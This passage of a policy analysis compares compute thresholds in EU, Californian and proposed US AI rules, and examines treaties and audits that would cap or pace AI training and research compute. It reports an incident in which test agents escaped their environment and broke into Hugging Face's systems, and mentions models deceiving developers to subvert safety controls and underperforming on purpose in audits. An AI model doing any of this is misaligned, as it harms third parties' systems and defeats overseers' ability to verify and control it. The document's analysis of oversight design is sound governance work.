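The recommendation depends on the assumption that the most dangerous models use the most compute. Anthropic says that some of its 2026 frontier models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. This claim is unverified, but it is evidence against the assumption. If it is true, a European threshold of 10^26 FLOP would remove the presumption from some of the models that Erben and colleagues want the authority to concentrate on. The Commission could still designate them, but it would lose the notification it is now supposed to receive before training starts.

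In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposes that American rules cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may take less compute in the future, and says a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

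In the framework, these conditions define a covered developer. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* instead says the rules should apply only to models above 10^25 FLOP from companies of that size. The difference affects small models from large companies. Under the framework, a covered developer would publish a risk report at least every six months on all the models it offers to outsiders, so the report would cover a distilled model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the rules applied only to models above 10^25 FLOP, the report could leave that model out.

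David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November 2026 to a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that it would burden smaller firms and independent developers, while companies with more money could absorb the cost and gain an advantage. The article puts leading frontier models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed figure.

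Sacks is right that fixed costs weigh more on small developers. A $1 million compliance cost would add 14% to the $7 million that Heim and Koessler estimate for the computing in a 10^25 run, but only 1.4% to the cost of a 10^26 run. *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, an opinion newsletter from AI Central, similarly objects that under the safety rules AI companies called for in September 2026, large laboratories could pay for legal departments and compliance teams more easily than developers of open models could.

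But the objection, as EconoTimes reports it, doesn't address the condition about revenue and research spending, which a firm that trains one $7 million model is very unlikely to meet. The figure of 10^27 is also uncertain. If Anthropic's account of its own models is accurate, some frontier models exceed the proposed threshold by less than a factor of ten.

The table applies the rules to four invented developers. Each has trained no model larger than the one shown.

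| Developer and its largest model | California's SB 53 | Anthropic's framework | EU presumption at 10^25 | EU presumption at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion AI revenue; 9 × 10^25 FLOP | Not covered | Covered | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| $100 million AI revenue, $400 million research; 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Covered, lighter duties | Not covered | Applies | Applies |
| $20 million AI revenue, $50 million research; 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Not covered | Not covered | Applies | Doesn't apply |
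| $5 billion AI revenue; 9 × 10^24 FLOP | Not covered | Not covered | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

The third developer is the kind of firm that Sacks wants to protect, and Anthropic's framework would exempt it. The second developer shows that Anthropic's proposal is narrower than SB 53 in one respect. California requires any developer above 10^26 FLOP to publish transparency reports and report serious incidents, whatever its revenue, but Anthropic would exempt such a developer if it was below both financial limits.

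The objection still partly holds, because a start-up with little revenue would be covered if it spent more than $1 billion on research, and the agency could propose lower limits at its yearly review. Anthropic says the agency's authority should come with procedural and judicial safeguards, but doesn't say how far the agency could change the criteria.

How much a false positive matters also depends on its consequences. Anthropic drafted a federal bill based on its framework and pitched it to members of Congress in October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold would therefore have to do tests and paperwork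 but could still release it. That makes a low threshold easier to defend than it would be if every covered model needed a licence.

The draft would also override certain state laws, including some of California's, so the federal threshold could also affect which models are subject to California's safety rules. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

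### California and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. McCandlish said the 10^26 threshold had left this incident outside the rules.

Whether he is right depends partly on how much compute OpenAI used to train the models involved, which according to AI Central were GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI hadn't released. If either took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, it was a frontier model under SB 53, and the compute threshold can't explain why the law didn't cover its part in the break-in.

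The definition of a reportable incident is a separate obstacle. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists what counts as a critical safety incident: unauthorised access to a model's weights, a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer to subvert safety controls. The law reserves "catastrophic" for outcomes such as 50 or more deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A break-in that injured nobody would probably be reportable only under the deception clause, if at all, so lowering the threshold to 10^25 would not have been enough to make every such incident reportable.

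Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) also identifies the law's high bar for reporting as its weakness. In September, Newsom told state agencies to recommend ways to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and to consider outside evaluators and emergency shutdowns.

The agencies responded in November with *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which calls for mandatory safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development and use, wider incident reporting, and state authority to order a shutdown. These recommendations are not binding until legislators act, and Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, reports that Newsom presented them as a blueprint for legislation.

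Sources differ on whom the standards would cover. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes standards that "all AI companies must follow", and its summary of the recommendations includes no compute threshold. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying the Turkish news agency Anadolu, describes duties for major developers of advanced models. If the state means all companies, the 10^26 threshold would no longer decide who has to meet the baseline. If it means major developers, legislators would still have to choose whether to define them by compute, capability or company size.

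In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) likewise treat which companies to cover as one of the design choices that will shape California's policy for years. They don't endorse a particular compute figure in their summary. They think the law should generate evidence about AI risks for later legislation. That is a reason to worry especially about false negatives, because California learns least about the developers it doesn't cover. By the time of publication, several contributors had moved to new jobs, including one at Anthropic, one at OpenAI and one at the state office that receives incident reports.

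The report describes SB 53 as trusting companies to manage risk while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. But *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the American campaign group ARI, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. If so, a better threshold would help only a little, because California would still have no routine way to check whether a developer had crossed it.

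### Other ways to decide coverage

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 largely because it selected models by size and cost instead of by the risk they posed. The experts he then asked for advice partly agreed. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025) reports that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended considering risk evaluations and a model's "downstream footprint" alongside its size.

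Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that the alternatives are worse for the initial decision about whom to examine. User numbers, demonstrated impact and spending track a model's performance less closely than compute does, and regulators can measure many of them only after release. The table compares the main candidates.

| Basis for coverage | When an official can know it | What she can check | Dangerous models she would miss |
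|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, from the plan | Chip records, parameter and token counts | Efficient and distilled ones |
| Capability tests | Once there is a model to test | Performance on the chosen tasks | Those with abilities nobody tested or the developer concealed |
| Revenue or research spending | Before training, from earlier accounts | Audited accounts | Those from small or new firms |
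| Number of users | After release | Customer records | Unreleased ones, and those with few users |

Capability tests are a poor way to decide which developers must run such tests, because every developer would have to run them to find out. Transformer argues that this would mean thousands of evaluations of models that predictably pose no risk, which many start-ups couldn't afford. There are also too few people to do the work. Anthropic wants independent evaluation to be compulsory but concedes that a mature system of evaluators doesn't exist yet. California has begun to build one with two laws from 2026, SB 813 on independent verification organisations and AB 1405 on a register of AI auditors.

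Transformer proposes setting the compute threshold just above the current generation of models, testing every model that crosses it, and raising it if the tests find nothing dangerous. This suits abilities that appear suddenly in the largest models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, whose early versions could do almost no arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The proposal does not address smaller models that gain the same ability a year later, a problem Transformer explicitly sets aside.

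Revenue and research spending are easy to check because companies already keep audited accounts. These figures show which companies can afford to comply, but not what a model can do. They also lag behind events. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose revenue grew from $100 million to $2 billion this year would not have the heavier duties until next year.

The number of users helps estimate how widely a fault would spread. It would not have helped with the unreleased model in the Hugging Face incident, because that model had no public users. It is also a poor guide to the risk that someone will use a model to make a weapon, because that person needs only one account.

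Most recent proposals combine several tests. A rule that applies only when all the tests are met covers fewer models, so it produces fewer false positives and more false negatives. Anthropic's framework combines compute and company size in this way. A rule covers more models when meeting any one test is enough. According to Transformer, some versions of SB 1047 extended evaluations to models with capabilities similar to those of models at the compute threshold, which Transformer calls "a bit of a fudge" but a sensible one. European law also lets a model qualify through either the compute presumption or designation.

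The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, has a longer list of measures of a company's scale, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, more than $500 million in annual AI research spending or AI revenue, training above 10^26 FLOP, and more than 500 AI staff. It also adds a requirement about the capability of the company's systems. A regulator could check most of the financial items from ordinary business records, but would still need to test the systems to check the capability requirement.

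A regulator could also use cheap tests to decide which models need a full examination. In the example with 200 models, it could fully examine the 20 models above 10^26 FLOP and ask the developers of the 60 between 10^25 and 10^26 only for standard benchmark results. If those results perfectly identified the 12 dangerous models among those 60, the regulator would carry out 32 full examinations instead of 80 and still miss only one dangerous model. Real benchmarks would flag some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, especially if developers knew that a low score would spare them a full examination. The regulator would therefore have to repeat some of the tests itself.

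## Monitoring agreements that limit or slow AI development

The European and American laws use compute to choose which companies and models to scrutinize. If the threshold is wrong, regulators examine the wrong models, but they may be able to correct the mistake later. An agreement to slow AI development instead limits compute itself. If the parties cap the compute used to train any model and developers then find better methods, capability keeps growing even though every party complies.

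It is also hard to tell when a cap is too low, because developers never train the harmless models it rules out, so nobody can test them to show that the cap was too strict.

Baker and colleagues point out that confirming a model used fewer than a given number of operations does not show that the rule achieves its purpose. Inspectors can check the parties' compute mostly from chip and data-centre records, but a separate analysis is needed to determine whether the limit still holds back capability.

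### A cap on single training runs

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an early draft of such an agreement, and would ban AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a longer draft, which has fifteen articles according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). The MIRI draft is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition.

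*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The parties could change both thresholds later.

The ban would start at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold. DeepSeek's R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24, are above that limit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one at that scale. The developer with the 9 × 10^24 FLOP model would have had to stop training a ninth of the way through. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much compute produces dangerous capabilities, and they think a cap that is too high would do far more harm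 than one that is too low.

The draft also bans groups of more than 16 H100s, or chips with equivalent computing power, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% utilisation, they would need about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and about five years to perform 10^24. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore hide a training run that needs approval from inspectors, but could hardly reach the banned level.

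Better training methods would shrink this margin. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. After three years, 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP would achieve the capability that required 10^24 FLOP at the start, and the 16 chips could perform that many operations in 67 days. To keep the original margin, the parties would have to cut the number of unmonitored chips to a third each year, which would leave less than one H100 after three years. Consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to reach the same capability. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

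The draft therefore restricts research on AI methods as well as training. Scher and colleagues give two further reasons to restrict research. First, progress can come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years of progress at the usual rate, and another jump like that might come with little warning. Second, researchers might find an approach other than deep learning that needs far less compute, and then the cap would hardly matter.

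New ideas leave much less trace than large training runs, so inspectors would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to monitor this part of the agreement. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that training runs between the two thresholds use only approved methods, such as those on a whitelist. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research. The restrictions would exempt safe, specialised applications such as self-driving cars.

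The cap itself might slow some of this research. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew with compute, so researchers limited to small training runs might overlook similar methods. But models trained with more compute than the cap allows would remain in use, and a developer could train small models on their outputs unless the approved methods excluded distillation.

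The draft also does little about inference compute. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning models may be weakening the link between large training runs and capability. They say controlling how people use a model would take more invasive measures, which is one reason they want the agreement in place before anyone trains a dangerous model.

### A limit on the share of compute spent on research

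A company can also slow its AI development by moving chips to other work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute and that an outside auditor verify the figures. The companies would then reduce the share they devote to capabilities research, which covers experiments on algorithms and data, producing training data, training more capable models, and running AI systems that help with any of these.

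Their example shows one company before and after the change.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, otherwise | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The proposal limits the combined share of the first two rows, which falls from 66% to 20%. If the company had 100,000 identical chips, it would move 46,000 to other work. Most of those would serve customers, so the company could earn revenue from chips it had been using for research.

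To produce these figures, the company would log every job on its chips, recording the type of chip, the time, the number of chip-hours, and other details that depend on the job. It would convert the chip-hours to a common unit, such as hours on an H100, because newer chips do more computation in an hour.

| Type of job | What else the company would log |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Who owns the job, its code and datasets, which AI agent started it, and which jobs and agents it started |
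| Serving customers | The customer's account, the model, the number of tokens, and whether the results feed into training |
| Running models internally | The account, the model, the number of tokens, and any AI research jobs launched |
| Monitoring | Who owns the job, the model, the number of tokens, and which jobs it monitors |

For the last three types, the company would also keep transcripts, except where it has promised not to retain the data.

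People and AI systems would then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it improves capability at all, even if it also improves safety. They admit they can't draw a sharp line between the two categories. About every two weeks, the company would publish the result with an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute.

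Those descriptions could expose misclassified work fairly quickly. If a tenth of the compute labelled as other research were really used for capabilities research, a random sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96% of the time. If the share were 2%, the chance would be only 45% for one sample, but 97% for six samples over three months. This assumes the descriptions are honest and a reader can recognise capabilities research.

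Sampling doesn't help with chips that never appear in the log. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, says auditors have to verify both that the visible compute follows the declared split and that no compute is hidden. Dean and Larsen think their basic scheme is too weak to do this when a company has strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even then, but that figure is a projection for a proposed system and hasn't yet been tested in an audit. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* is more sceptical, predicting that checking only totals, such as a model's training compute or the split between training and inference, won't be enough.

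If the 6% error refers to a company's total compute, it is small compared with a cut from 66% to 20%. The true share after the cut might be 26%, but an auditor could still be confident that the company had made most of the cut. The same error would matter much more under AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposes that companies use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. That leaves 5% for capabilities research, and with an error of six points the true share could be 11%.

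The same error would make a cap like MIRI's impossible to verify. In two weeks, 100,000 H100s provide 33.6 million chip-hours, and 6% of that is about 2 million, as much as 6,000 chips provide. At 40% utilisation, those 6,000 chips could perform 10^24 operations in five days.

Larsen and Dean (2026) introduce the proposal on the AI Futures Project's blog and roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (very rapid progress driven by AI systems that improve AI) by a year. They say a year is probably too short to prevent a disaster and that governments should use it to put stronger rules in place. They add that they aren't very confident in any single detail.

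The delay depends on how fast companies add chips, because the limit applies to a share of compute rather than an amount. Suppose a company's total compute triples every year. Cutting the research share from 66% to 20% reduces research compute by a factor of 3.3, but after 13 months of growth the company has as much research compute as before. If progress depended only on research compute, the company would stay about 13 months behind where it would have been without the limit. By the same reasoning, a 15% limit would cause a 16-month delay, somewhat longer than Larsen and Dean's estimate.

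### Whether better methods defeat a compute limit

Critics of compute limits can point to recent progress at Anthropic. METR, which evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

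If METR is right, an inspector who watched only the size of training runs would have missed the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily check the finding, because it relies on private data and on Anthropic's own capability index. But it fits Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP. Both suggest that an agreement has to track what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

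Supporters of a limit on research compute reply that finding better methods also takes compute. Researchers test new methods by training models with them, and an AI system that does research needs chips to run on. Both uses count towards Dean and Larsen's 20% limit. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is only part of what that limit covers. Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments supports this reply.

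Some arguments against an intelligence explosion also suggest that limiting compute would slow AI development. Noahpinion summarises Ramez Naam's argument that research has diminishing returns, so faster progress will take exponentially more compute and money. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last. If they are right, a company that loses two-thirds of its research compute should slow down noticeably. However, METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, although Mowshowitz notes that the published report leaves out the analysis of bottlenecks.

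None of this evidence shows how much progress a company would still make after such a cut. It could drop its least promising experiments first and lose much less than two-thirds of its useful results. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds that each step up in capability takes several times more compute, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute loses less capability than one might expect.

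If a 3.3-fold cut made the company's training runs smaller but didn't slow its search for better methods, its models would be about 0.2 points lower on the index that Ho, Denain and colleagues built. That is roughly four to five months of progress at the frontier. If progress in methods also depended entirely on research compute, the delay would be closer to the 13 months above. The reply matters a great deal because most of the expected delay comes from slower progress in methods.

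On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pre-training its next leading model by at least six weeks. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei acknowledged that this would offset part of the delay. Lifland warns that delaying only training runs builds up a "software overhang", a stock of unused methods that could produce a sudden jump in capability when training resumes. Competitors could also steal those methods during the delay. Lifland therefore prefers to limit research compute.

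An agreement can also directly limit how much AI systems speed up research. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies be allowed to do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would have little effect if AI doesn't help researchers much, and a large effect if it does. By contrast, a constant limit on the share of compute used for research would add most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, when the AI Futures Project thinks that time is least useful. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider the two kinds of limit about equally good, slightly prefer the compute limit, and would ideally combine them.

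### Testing whether a limit still works

Unlike compute records, periodic capability tests can reveal that models have improved even though everyone complied. Lifland considers such measurements highly desirable for every proposal to slow AI development. The AI Futures Project would have auditors test companies' internal models, partly on private benchmarks, and use the results to adjust the compute limits. Internal models matter because companies may use them for research long before releasing them. Mowshowitz says someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that the rate of progress hadn't changed, apart from one jump.

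Suppose that every six months, inspectors test the best model trained with compute just under the cap of 10^24 FLOP. If the ban on research works, the score should hardly rise. If methods improve as fast as Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated, the score should rise by about 0.15 points on their index every six months, the same gain as from using 2.4 times as much compute. After a year, the score would be 0.3 points higher, and a model at the cap would perform like one trained with the original methods and about six times the compute.

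One test may not be enough to distinguish these cases. If each score has a standard error of 0.05, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 0.07. A rise of 0.15 is about twice that, enough to justify an investigation. A rise of 0.3 is about four times that and very unlikely to be chance. The parties could agree in advance to review the cap after a rise of 0.15 and to lower it after a rise of 0.3 unless they jointly decided otherwise. After a rise of 0.3, they would have to lower the cap to about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP to return new models to the original level.

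Lowering the cap wouldn't make existing models weaker. The parties therefore have to act before models reach the level they fear, with enough margin for progress between tests and during negotiations. If AI doubles the speed of research on methods, capability could rise by 0.3 points between tests six months apart, instead of 0.15. The parties should then test more often or set the trigger lower, even if no model has yet reached it.

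Inspectors also need to know why scores rose. Each time they test new models, they could retest an old one with the newest tools and inference budgets. If the old model's score has not risen, developers have found better training methods or data, and a lower compute cap or stricter research limits would help. If it has risen as much as the scores of new models, the gain came from how people run the models, and no limit on training would remove it.

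To check a limit on the share of compute used for capabilities research, auditors can compare a company's progress with its earlier progress. If a company reports that it cut this share from 66% to 20%, but its models improve as much over the next year as they did over the last, it may be hiding research, or research may need less compute than the agreement assumed. Auditors should look for hidden compute first. If they find none, the parties have to lower the permitted share or also limit the use of AI in research.

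Companies could start such tests before any limit applies. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that governments decide in advance how much automation of AI research is too dangerous, and encourage companies to move resources away from the riskiest research only once companies have passed that point. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI also meant its proposal to compare models by loss as a way to pace AI development. Falling loss at constant compute would show that pre-training methods were improving.

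Flat scores are much weaker evidence than rising ones, because a company could make its model underperform on purpose or submit a model weaker than its best. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect deliberate underperformance by fine-tuning the model on AI research tasks and having AI systems search the company's work for signs of it.

Testing a country's AI models requires deep access, which rival countries may refuse. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the tests in a protected part of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, so neither side sees the other's secrets. Inspectors could also check that the model they test is the one the country trained or uses. However, existing chips may not be secure enough to withstand a determined government, and this method can't reveal a model that the country never declared.
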